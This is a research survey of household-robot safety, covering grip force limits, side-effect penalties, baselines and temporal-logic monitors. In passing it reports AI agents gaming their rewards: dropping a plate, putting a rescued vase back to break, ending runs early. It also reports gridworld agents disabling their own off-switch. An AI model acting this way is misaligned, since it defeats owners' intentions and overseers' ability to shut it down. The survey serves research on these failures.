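GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, and in 4% it did so without damage. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, and in 8% it did so without damage. The researchers used the model as released, with no training on their tasks, and counted a run as safe only if it caused no damage at all, which is stricter than requiring health above 95. The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 runs. With 25 runs, the model would have opened the door 23 times, once without damage.

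Measuring only safe completion can also miss damage done in failed runs, which an owner would want to know about. When GR00T had to move food from a counter into a microwave, it succeeded in only 20% of runs, and none of those runs caused damage. But average health over all runs was 29 out of 100, so the failed runs must have done the damage.

The same signal can improve training. The team had people steer simulated robots through five tasks, half the time with health bars on the screen, and trained policies on the recordings. A policy trained on every recording of countertop wiping finished the task in all of its runs but stayed safe in only 35% of them. Policies did better when the team trained them only on recordings made with health bars, or only on recordings in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above.

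In another experiment, a program practiced putting a plate on a counter by trial and error and was rewarded for bringing the plate closer to its target. It learned to drop the plate, since falling is the quickest way down. When the reward also subtracted damage, the program placed the plate safely in over 80% of runs, compared with almost none before. Subtracting damage is a penalty, not a safety specification, because a large enough reward could still outweigh a broken plate. The paper also describes a stricter form that sets a fixed limit on expected damage.

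On a physical Franka arm, the team compared a policy trained on filtered recordings with one trained on recordings made without health bars. Each policy had ten trials at shelving the cereal box among fragile things and ten at pouring water near a laptop. With the filtered recordings, unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a bottle or wetting the laptop, fell from 75% of trials to 15%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with so few trials. Completion barely changed, at 70% and 75%.

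The policies received object positions as numbers, whereas a home robot would have to work them out from its cameras. The trials also didn't test the thresholds, because nobody measured the load at which a real glass broke. The trials do show that a rough damage score is good enough to pick out careful demonstrations.

### Between slipping and crushing

A robot that carries the owner's glass above shin height must not let go of it, and must not crush it either. *Human-Centric Grasp State Assessment* (2026) describes the balance: too little force lets an object slide, and too much damages it, with limits that depend on its material and stiffness. The rule for a grip is a window:

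always ( Holding(robot, x) implies F_slip(x) ≤ grip ≤ F_damage(x) )

When two fingers grip an object from opposite sides, friction has to carry its weight. If the object has mass m and the friction coefficient is μ, the fingers need a combined force of at least mg/μ. A 60-gram egg with μ = 0.5 needs 1.2 N, or about 0.6 N per finger. If the shell is wet and μ falls to 0.1, each finger has to press with 2.9 N. Accelerating the wet egg upward at 5 m/s² raises that to 4.4 N.

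Park and colleagues calculate the upper limit from physics. Ordinary robot simulators treat objects as rigid, so a simulated egg cannot crack. The team runs the simulation and records where, in which direction and how hard the fingers press. They then apply force at the same points to a detailed model of the egg, with soft silicone pads on the fingers. The smallest force that meets a damage criterion is the threshold for that grip. The material data for their 91 objects come mostly from published measurements.

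The criterion for the egg is the stress at which the shell starts to crack, and the median threshold is about 5 N per finger. In published tests, breaking an eggshell from outside took about 49 N. Both numbers can be right because the first crack opens on the inside of the shell under the pad and stops there. American grading rules downgrade an egg with even a hairline crack, but a cook about to fry it would not care, so the threshold changes about tenfold depending on what counts as broken. As a check, the team reproduced compression tests on half eggshells. The model's breaking loads were 8 to 21% above the measured ones, which is fairly close but errs on the unsafe side.

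The team then tested ten publicly available VLAs with a simulated WidowX arm, in 12 runs for each model and object. Excluding the sturdiest objects, the models completed 48.3% of runs, but only 13.5% without exceeding a damage threshold. With the egg, they succeeded in 45% of runs but kept the shell intact in less than 1%. Every grip the researchers analysed had a usable window. The models missed it because they nearly always commanded the gripper to close fully, whatever it was holding, and their training data often record only "open" or "closed".

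After one model was retrained on data relabelled with a suitable closing target for each object, its safe completions rose from 13.9% to 25%, but its overall completions fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The retraining also differed from the original training in other ways, so the new labels may not explain the whole change.

These results depend on the gripper's settings. Halving the force that a given closing command produces, which is equivalent to doubling every threshold, raised safe completion across the ten models from 13.5% to 24.9%. The calculations cover only squeezing, not drops or knocks, and still need testing on real objects.

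### Finding the right grip by touch

People adjust their grip within a moment of touching something. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, give a robot a similar ability for fruit and vegetables, with fingertips that photograph their own soft surface as it deforms. They also refine the friction formula:

μF + τA = mg

Here A is the contact area and τ measures how strongly the two surfaces cling per unit of area. A ripe peach spreads against the fingertip, so it takes less force to hold than a hard object of the same weight.

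The robot works in three stages:

1. It recognises the kind of object, say a nectarine, and starts from the typical weight, softness and friction of nectarines. The researchers measured 270 items of 52 kinds to get these values.
2. As the fingers close, it estimates softness from how the contact area grows with force.
3. As it lifts, it estimates weight and friction from the way the fingertip surface shears and slips.

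A trained network updates the estimates 250 times a second, and the gripper follows the resulting minimum force. The researchers compared methods on 5,000 simulated grasps. They measured the error per finger, relative to the smallest force that would have held the object.

| Method | Average error | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 N | 2.18 N | 100% |
| Typical values for that kind of object | 0.70 N | 89% |
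| Estimates updated by touch | 0.51 N | 95% |
| Touch, with a safety margin | 1.00 N | 99% |

The gentler grips drop things more often, and adding a margin loses much of the precision. The network estimated weight well, with a correlation of 0.88 between estimated and true values, but friction poorly, at 0.28, which is a weakness because friction sets the lower edge of the window. The researchers also tested a real robot on 29 fruits and vegetables, three times each. Special lighting showed signs of bruising under an apple's skin after a constant 3 N grip and after a grip based on typical values, but not after the touch-based grip.

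Less specialised hardware may be enough. In *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026), Pavlic, Geier and colleagues combine force and torque sensing with a coarse gripper that accepts only position commands. They report that the gripper held objects of varied shape, weight and stiffness without slipping or excessive deformation.

### Guessing from a photograph

A robot needs to estimate how much force to use before it touches an object. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, to estimate from a single photograph the smallest force that will lift the object.

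Without further help, the models tended to put invented numbers into a textbook physics formula. For an opened 236-gram box of crackers, one model assumed a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and calculated a grip force of 5.5 N, which crushed the box. The robot's flexible fingers wrap around objects and hold them far better than the formula predicts. For a champagne glass that needed 1 N, the models' estimates ranged from 3.6 to 7 N.

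The researchers then measured the true minimum for 129 objects. For most of them, the robot started at 0.25 N and tightened its fingers by about 2 mm whenever the object slipped. Before each new guess, each model received the measurements for a few similar objects. With six examples, the average error of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 1.52 N to 0.43 N. These figures are for both fingers together.

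In 150 grasps of 30 objects on the real robot, with a faster model, the share of appropriate forces rose from 63% to 87%. Excessive force fell from 34% to 1.3%, but forces too weak to hold the object rose from 3% to 11.3%. A slip detector that tightened the grip prevented failure in all of the weak cases. A force counted as appropriate if the grip held and the force was under three times the minimum and within 4 N of it. This definition doesn't require the object to be unharmed, and a paper cup still crumpled slightly at 0.5 N. A photograph also can't show whether an opaque bottle is full.

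All of these methods estimate the slipping force. A robot can measure that force harmlessly by starting with a gentle grip and tightening it. Measuring the crushing force this way would crush the object, so that limit has to come from material data, tests on similar objects or people's judgement. *Human-Centric Grasp State Assessment* uses people's judgement, and starts a vision-language model from a small number of human ratings of grasps.

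Since both limits are estimates, a cautious robot should raise the lower limit and reduce the upper one. For the dry egg, adding three times the average error of Beveridge and Nayar's method to the slipping force gives 2.1 N per finger. Allowing for the eggshell model's largest error lowers the cracking force to 4.2 N, which leaves a comfortable range of grip forces. For the wet egg, the lower limit rises to 4.5 N, so no grip satisfies the rule. The robot would have to dry the egg first or carry it in a bowl.

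## Penalising unrequested changes instead of listing fragile things

A damage threshold protects only objects that somebody has identified and measured, and nobody will measure everything in a home. The robot can instead avoid *side effects*, which are changes to the home that the task doesn't require. This approach needs no list of fragile objects. Fetching water doesn't require moving the vase, so the robot should leave it alone, whatever it is made of.

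### Two constraints for a planner

An early version of this idea comes from Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*. They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and added two constraints on the plans. Here C is any statement about an object x:

- dont-disturb(C): for every x, if C(x) is true at the start, then always C(x)
- restore(C): for every x, if C(x) is true at the start, then C(x) is true at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false

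The first constraint overrides the owner's orders, and the second gives way to them.

Both refer to the state at the start, so the robot isn't held responsible for earlier damage, such as the old crack in the vase. If C limits the damage level, for example level(x) ≤ 2, the robot is also forbidden to smash the cracked vase.

Weld and Etzioni's worked example concerns a software agent. Its owner orders it to bring a disk below 90% full and gives it one constraint:

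dont-disturb( OnTape(f) or OnDisk(f) )

The planner considers deleting paper.tex, a manuscript with no copy on tape. It compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds that the two clash if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow*: go ahead if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because the file is still on the disk.
2. *Confront*: if the action has the bad effect only under some condition, make that condition false first. This fails because deleting a file always removes it.
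3. *Evade*: satisfy the constraint in another way. Here the planner can add a step that copies the file to tape.
4. *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to free space.

In the finished plan, the agent copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes the original. If the tape drive is broken and no other file can be deleted, the agent disobeys the order.

A robot that has to wipe the vase's shelf could use the second response. Wiping knocks the vase off only if the vase is on the shelf, so the robot lifts it down first. To satisfy the constraint restore(On(vase, shelf)), the planner then adds a step that puts it back. It plans such clean-up only after it has found a safe plan for the goal, and it abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. It doesn't reconsider the original plan, so it may leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided.

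The method assumes that the robot knows the whole state of the world, that every action has a predictable effect, and that nobody else changes anything. A home with a toddler violates all three assumptions. Someone also has to write each condition C, although one statement can cover every file or every cup. Weld and Etzioni also point out that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, but a robot should not break more than it needs. Finding the plan that breaks the fewest may require comparing every possible plan.

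### The vase problem and relative reachability

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Since the reward does not account for the vase, the robot knocks it over because that is faster than going around. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but it will not protect a lamp in the next room.

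Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that does not name any object. At each step the robot receives

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, the baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

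They base d on which states the robot can still reach. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the robot can get from state x to state s, however long it takes, and 0 if it cannot. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states s:

d = average of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

In a small example world with four states, the vase is intact or broken and the robot stands on the left or the right. The robot starts on the left with the vase intact. The table shows which states the robot can reach if it does nothing, moves right or breaks the vase.

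| State s | Does nothing | Moves right | Breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, robot left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase intact, robot right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, robot left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase broken, robot right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty d** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Breaking the vase makes two of the four states permanently unreachable, so its penalty is 0.5. Moving has no penalty because the robot can move back. In a second version, R is multiplied by a factor such as 0.99 for each step the robot needs to reach s. Moving then has a penalty of about 0.005 if moving and breaking the vase each take one step.

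The weight β must be high enough to deter unnecessary breaking but low enough to allow necessary breaking. Suppose a detour around the vase reduces the reward by 1 point, a fried egg adds 50, and breaking either object subtracts 0.5β. With any β between 2 and 100, the robot avoids breaking the vase and still cooks the egg. But if the vase blocks the only route to an errand worth 50 points, a robot with β = 10 will break it. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, just as it can outweigh the damage scores used in training.

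The measure also doesn't account for an object's value. If the vase is replaced with a matchstick that is either whole or snapped, the table stays the same, so the penalty for snapping the match is 0.5. The penalty can even be higher than for breaking the vase. If an intact match could lie in five places and an intact vase could stand in three, and each has one broken state, then snapping the match makes 5/6 of its states unreachable, while breaking the vase makes 3/4 of its states unreachable.

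Krakovna and colleagues designed the average to fix a flaw in a simpler penalty, which only considers whether the robot can get back to the baseline. Under that penalty, a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without any further penalty. Relative reachability penalises each further vase, but by a shrinking amount. With many vases, the penalty is 0.5 for the first, 0.25 for the second and about 0.03 for the fifth, because each break halves the number of states the robot can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people, which would bring back the question of what the owner cares about.

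The exact calculation is also too large for a home because it compares all pairs of states. Ten objects with ten possible places each already produce 10¹⁰ states and 10²⁰ pairs. The researchers say the calculation isn't tractable beyond *gridworlds*, in which a simulated agent moves around a small board of squares.

### Preserving the ability to do other tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with tasks. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, each of which stands for some other task the robot might have to do. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the robot could still collect on auxiliary task i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that task as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses

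penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose there are three auxiliary tasks, arranging flowers in the vase, setting the table and lighting a candle, and the robot could earn 10 on each if it did nothing now. Breaking the vase cuts the first to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 10/30 of λ. Snapping the only match brings the same penalty. Here, though, the designer can make the two penalties differ by dropping the candle task or adding more tasks that need the vase.

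Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary rewards need not describe sensible tasks. They drew the rewards at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They attribute this to abilities being connected. A crate stuck in a corner, for example, gets in the way of many goals. On five gridworlds, they compared AUP with relative reachability and with an agent that had no penalty.

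| Behaviour the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

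The AUP agent in the last column had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with their design choices, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about reachability.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from dodging a shutdown, because doing so keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages improvements. A robot that mends the broken lock on a cupboard can do more afterwards, so it is penalised for the repair. The weight λ also needs to be chosen carefully. In these gridworlds, with λ above 1, the agent never finished by reaching its goal, because ending the episode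 cuts every auxiliary reward to zero and the penalty then exceeds the reward.

### Choosing the baseline

Both penalties compare the home with a baseline state, and each choice of baseline has produced a different kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | The home as it would be if | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | nothing had changed since the task began | The robot blocks other people's actions |
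| Inaction | the robot had done nothing since the task began | The robot undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot ignores harm that idleness would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt. They scored 0, where 1 is the best possible, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. By the same logic, a household robot would take a cake away to stop people eating it.

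With the inaction baseline, the agent lets the sushi reach the customer because the customer would have eaten it anyway. The baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps incurring the penalty. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a home robot told to catch a falling glass could catch it and then drop it.

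The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Relative reachability and AUP did best with this baseline across Krakovna and colleagues' tests. However, the baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. When a robot sets a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, so the program has to predict what would happen if the robot then stayed idle, both with and without that action.

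Doing nothing isn't always harmless. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a car that uses inaction as its baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues define inaction as having the same effect as switching the agent off, which can make a walking humanoid fall. If the humanoid is carrying a bowl of soup, the fall would spill it, so the robot gets no penalty for slopping some onto the rug. A household robot would do better with its tested fallback as the baseline, provided that the fallback works from every state.

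### Inferring what owners care about

All these penalties also deter the robot from changes the owner would welcome. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the state of the home as evidence of what people want. If people have walked around a room for years and the vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been avoiding it.

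Their algorithm assumes that the person, Alice, acts roughly in line with some reward that gives weights θ to features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each θ it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the room as the robot finds it:

p(room now | θ) = Σ p(past ending in this room | θ)

The algorithm then picks the θ that makes the present room most likely and combines it with the reward for the robot's task. In the vase room, a person acting on a θ that ignores breakage would often have left a broken vase, so the algorithm gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot goes around the vase.

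Two other tests involve a toy train running on a track. In the first, a robot penalised for any change in the room's features smashed the train at once, because a moving train's location keeps changing, while the robot with inferred preferences left it alone. In the second, the train needed a new battery. One of the two spare batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and the robot supplied the other battery. With relative reachability, the robot treated using up a battery as a side effect and let the train stop unless its task reward included the train.

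The algorithm failed to protect a vase that stood far from Alice's route. She would not have broken it whatever she wanted, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. This failure depends on the robot knowing where Alice had started, but it suggests that an heirloom nobody goes near would get the least protection. A robot could also infer from a sink full of dirty plates that the owner likes plates in the sink, by the same reasoning that led the robot in another test to pick apples because there were already apples in a basket. The programmers also gave the algorithm a feature that counts broken vases, so they had already decided what "broken" means.

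A robot can also learn which side effects to avoid by asking people. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) train a robot to choose both which situations to ask about and how to ask. It may request approval, a correction or a ranking of two actions, depending on how much it expects to learn and how much effort the answer takes. A classifier extends the answers to new situations and assigns each action a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. In their example, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect and breaking it on a hard floor is a severe one, a distinction that relative reachability cannot make. They tested the method only in simulation and assumed that people answer immediately and correctly.

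In some cases it is easier to change the room. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) describe a method in which a person makes small changes that prevent side effects without hindering the robot. For example, the person could move the vase from near the edge of the low shelf to a higher shelf.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

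The rule that permits intended breaking contains a predicate, RobotWorsens, that needs a theory of causation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer one that also covers value. They start from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and add a number for how much each outcome is worth to the person and a default value. Roughly, an action harms someone if

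1. the outcome is worth less to that person than the default, and
2. the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome in place of a better one.

Suppose the owner values an evening with the vase whole at 10 and with the vase broken at 3, and the default is 8. A robot that knocks the vase over does harm, since 3 is below 8 and standing still would have led to 10. A robot that serves water in a plain glass when the owner would have preferred a nicer one might lead to an evening worth 9, which isn't harm because 9 is still above the default.

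The word "caused" needs its own definition, because a robot can cause damage that would have happened without it. Suppose the robot knocks a vase off a shelf a moment before a child's ball would have hit it. The vase would have broken anyway, so a test that only asks whether the damage would have been avoided without the robot's action wrongly concludes that the robot didn't cause it. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) states the fix, which is to hold some other facts as they actually were and then change the action. The ball did not in fact hit the vase. If we hold that fixed and remove the robot's blow, the vase stays whole, so the robot caused the breakage.

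*Counterfactual harm* (2022), a rival account, criticises this freedom to choose which facts to hold fixed, since it can make harmless actions count as harmful. It also objects to the definition taking the worst case over every alternative action. Its own definition compares the action with one default action, so the baseline problem returns. A robot that lets a glass roll off the table does harm if the default is to catch it, but not if the default is to stand still. Both definitions also depend on what each outcome is worth to the person, so they share the drawback of defining breakage by lost value.

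### Evidence from richer simulations

Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff extended AUP beyond small gridworlds in 2020. They tested it in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and an agent can destroy them while doing its task. With only one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

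There is little evidence on either penalty in realistic homes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes such measures as limited to simple environments like gridworlds, largely because they require the agent to observe the full state. AUP has successors, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), but that paper is about supervising AI systems in general. Researchers who simulate households mostly use a simpler measure, how far objects have moved.

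Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot to carry objects through the rooms of AI2-THOR. Their best agent trained on the task alone succeeded in 82.7% of runs, but in only 35.5% without moving anything else by more than about a centimetre in total. They then added a penalty:

r + λ (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

Here dₜ is the total distance of all other objects from their starting places at step t. Over a run the terms nearly cancel, leaving a penalty for the final displacement, so the robot can push a chair aside with little penalty if it puts it back. It did this in about 5% of runs. Because the baseline is the starting state, a robot in a home with people would earn reward for returning a chair that somebody had just moved on purpose.

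Robots trained with the penalty from the beginning mostly learned to pick up the object, collect the reward for that, and end the run about seven steps later, before they could disturb anything. Average success fell to 18%. Ni and colleagues got much better results by first training the robot without the penalty and adding it afterwards. The robot then succeeded in 80.1% of runs, but did so without disturbing anything in only 46.5%.

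*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, November 2026) reports similar results from testing a two-armed robot on 80 tasks in simulated kitchens, an office and a study. It counts an unsafe event if an object outside the task moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the arm keeps pressing on fixed furniture with more than 10 N. In rooms without extra objects, the best of three VLAs, π0.5, completed 70% of runs, and 66% without an unsafe event. With six to fifteen extra objects in the robot's way, those figures fell to 61% and 48%. Most of the drop came with the first six objects.

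Training data made a large difference. On twelve of the tasks, a model trained only on recordings from uncluttered rooms completed 16% of cluttered runs without an unsafe event. A model trained on the same number of cluttered recordings, made by a motion planner that steers around obstacles, completed 38%. In tasks that chain several steps, the share of runs with an unsafe event rose from 19% to 32%, and the increase came entirely from failed runs.

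Distance moved is a poor measure of harm, though it is easy to compute. By that measure, a magazine that slides 2 cm is an unsafe event, but a laptop soaked where it stands is not. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, argue for judging consequences, since a robot often has to push one thing aside to reach another. They examined the BEHAVIOR benchmark, which scores only the final state of the objects named in the goal, so a robot loses no points for dropping a chopping board that the goal doesn't name. Their revised score deducts for dropped objects and adds goals for supporting ones such as the board, though in one of their examples the score falls only from 0.67 to 0.63. To keep the calculation manageable, they count only objects that the task description mentions, so a robot could smash a vase on a shelf it passes and keep its full score.

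## Rules about order and history in temporal logic

Penalties for side effects compare the home with a baseline, so they can't detect a robot that handles raw chicken and then sets a clean plate on the table. The plate ends up where the owner wanted it and looks like any other, but the harm comes from the order in which the robot touched things.

Many household rules are about the order of events. A robot should keep a steady grip on a glass until it puts the glass down, empty the microwave before putting in another dish, and turn the stove off after using it. Temporal logic can express these rules with "always", "eventually" and "until". To check them, a monitor has to remember some of what has happened. For example, if a robot must wash its hand between touching raw meat and touching a plate, the monitor only has to remember whether the hand has touched raw meat since its last wash.

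### From a grasp rule to an alarm

Huang and colleagues, whose benchmark tags objects with properties such as "raw" or "fragile", use such rules to check simulated robots doing kitchen chores. Their template for a steady grip is

always ( Grasped(x) implies ( StableGrasp(x) until Released(x) ) )

A program turns the formula into a *deterministic finite automaton*, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to which predicates are true at each time step. The grip rule needs three states.

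| Current state | Predicates at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Not grasped, or released | Waiting |
| Waiting | Grasped and stable, not released | Holding |
| Waiting | Grasped but not stable, not released | Alarm |
| Holding | Released | Waiting |
| Holding | Stable, not released | Holding |
| Holding | Not stable, not released | Alarm |

Suppose the robot picks up a glass of water and the glass tips on the way to the table. The automaton starts in Waiting, moves to Holding when the robot's fingers close, and moves to Alarm when the glass tips. It doesn't need a recording of the run, because its current state contains everything about the past that matters to the rule.

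Taken literally, the formula gives false alarms and misses real failures. A run that ends while the robot is still holding the glass correctly counts as a violation because the release never happens. If the glass slips out of the closing fingers and lands on the counter, the monitor may count this as a release and raise no alarm. Contact readings also flicker, so the fingers can seem to let go for a single step.

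Huang and colleagues therefore replace the template with two checks:

- The grip check requires the object to move with the hand for as long as the robot holds it. It uses the weaker "until", which doesn't require a release.
- The drop check applies whenever a grasp ends. It requires a sign that the robot meant to let go, such as opening fingers or a surface already supporting the object. It ignores a brief loss of contact if the object never left the gripper.

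The definitions of the predicates matter as much as the formulas. The monitor runs 20 times a second, and the grip check reports a slip if the object shifts by 3 cm or turns by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) relative to the hand from one step to the next. A shift of 3 cm per step is a speed of 0.6 m/s, but a glass that slides through the fingers at 0.1 m/s shifts by only 5 mm per step, so the grip check never reports the slip. At best, the drop check reports a drop once the glass has fallen out of the hand.

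Rules with "eventually" need a further change because a monitor can't report a violation until the run ends. Before then, the required event may still happen. Huang and colleagues give these rules a deadline of 100 steps, or five seconds. For example, a cup must come to rest within five seconds after the robot lets go of it.

### Eight categories of rules

The full set contains 20 formulas in eight categories. The researchers drew on American guidance on workplace hazards and food hygiene.

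| Category | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | Avoid lasting contact with anything the task doesn't involve |
| Grasp stability | Keep a steady grip until it deliberately lets go |
| Release stability | Leave each object at rest on a suitable support |
| Cross-contamination | Touch nothing clean after raw food until it has washed |
| Action onset | Start an action only when it is safe, for example when the path to the object is clear |
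| Mechanism | Back off if a door or drawer hits an obstacle |
| Containment | Get poured or transferred contents into the intended container |
| Enclosure and access | Reach into a cupboard only when it is fully open, let go only once the object is inside, and never add food to an occupied microwave |

Some definitions are odd for a home. A forbidden contact counts only if it lasts more than a second, whatever its force. A robot that leans gently on a cupboard therefore breaks the contact rule, but one that knocks a vase off a shelf with a quick swing of its elbow doesn't. A damage threshold would give the opposite results.

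The hygiene rule has a similar one-second tolerance, so a quick touch of raw chicken doesn't count as contamination. The simulator has no washing step, so once a robot is contaminated, it can't touch anything clean for the rest of the run without breaking the rule. In many tasks, raw food lies on boards and plates at the start, so a robot that does the task exactly as demonstrated can still break the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore treat these violations as a feature of the benchmark rather than as failures of the robots.

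### How often robots break the rules

Counting violations alone would reward idleness, because a robot that never picks anything up can't drop anything. The researchers instead divide the number of violations by the number of events that trigger the rule, such as the start of a grasp. A robot that grasps 40 objects and drops two scores 0.05, while a robot that grasps two and drops one scores 0.5, even though it dropped fewer.

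The tests covered seven trained policies: π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.5, GR00T N1.6, RLDX-1, OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy. All seven did 40 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, and all except OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy also did 50 household tasks in the kitchen simulator RoboCasa365. Each policy had 50 runs per task.

| | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke at least one rule, range across policies | 29–42% | 3–27% |
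| Rule checks that the policies failed | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Rule checks that human demonstrations failed | 0.73% | 0.10% |

Robots broke rules even in successful runs, at a rate of 0.7 to 4.1 violations per 100 triggers, depending on the policy and the benchmark. In failed runs the rate was 1.7 to 7 times as high. A low rate per trigger can still affect many runs, because the contact rule alone triggers between 8 and 19 times in an average kitchen run. With 15 triggers and a 2% chance of a violation each time, about 26% of runs would contain at least one violation if the events were independent. But violations cluster, and RoboCasa365 runs with any violation of the contact rule have three or four on average.

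Robots break rules more often in longer tasks. In RoboCasa365, they broke a rule in 12% of runs of the simplest tasks and 60% of runs of the longest ones.

More capable robots are not always safer. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 with different training. Success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per trigger stayed at about 0.05. The most successful version dropped or tilted objects less often but missed the intended container more often, and it still broke a rule in 35.5% of runs. In LIBERO, by contrast, the more successful policies broke fewer rules.

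All these figures depend on the details of the monitor and the runs. The paper also reports a violation rate of 71.8% for what appears to be the same model on the same tasks, in an experiment carried over from its first version. In that experiment, a long prompt listing the safety rules lowered the violation rate only to 65.1%, while the success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%.

The monitor's alarms look reliable. A reviewer checked all 81 violations it reported in the human demonstrations and agreed with every one. The reviewer looked at only 19 cases in which the monitor reported no violation, so the audit is weak evidence about how many violations the monitor misses.

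Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, built 200 tabletop tasks around safety rules of this kind, each with an automaton as its monitor. Two of the six task families concern order. In one of them the robot must close a jar before lifting it:

( not Lifted(jar) ) until Closed(jar)

The researchers use the weaker "until" because the strict version would count a robot that does nothing as unsafe. The drawback is that an idle robot then counts as safe. Policies not trained on these tasks appeared safe in 78–83% of runs but completed at most 1.8%. In at least half of those safe runs, the robot never touched a task object. It broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs in which it did touch one.

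After training on demonstrations that had passed the same monitors, the policies completed 7.5–29.8% of runs safely, but 6–21% of their successful runs broke a rule. Two policies, π0 and π0.5, had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%) but broke rules in 23.8% and 17.5% of runs.

### Scoring how far a rule is met

An automaton treats a robot that comes 1 cm too close to a child the same as one that runs into the child. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) gives each rule a score, which is positive if the robot meets the rule and negative if it doesn't. The size of the score shows the margin:

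- A condition such as distance ≥ 0.5 m scores the distance minus 0.5 m.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a robot carrying water must stay at least half a metre from a child for ten seconds, and its distances from the child during that time are 1.2, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.9 m. The margins are 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.4 m, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.05 m. If the closest approach had been 0.4 m, the score would be −0.1 m.

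STL also attaches time limits to its operators. For example, the rule "Eventually within 20 seconds, the drawer is at most 1 cm open" scores −5 cm if the drawer's smallest opening in that time is 6 cm.

The scores are hard to combine when rules have different units. If one rule has a margin of 0.05 m and another a margin of 3 N, "and" takes the smaller number, 0.05. With the distance in centimetres, the margins are 5 and 3, so it gives 3. An engineer therefore has to put the margins on a common scale, which means deciding how many newtons of margin are equivalent to one centimetre.

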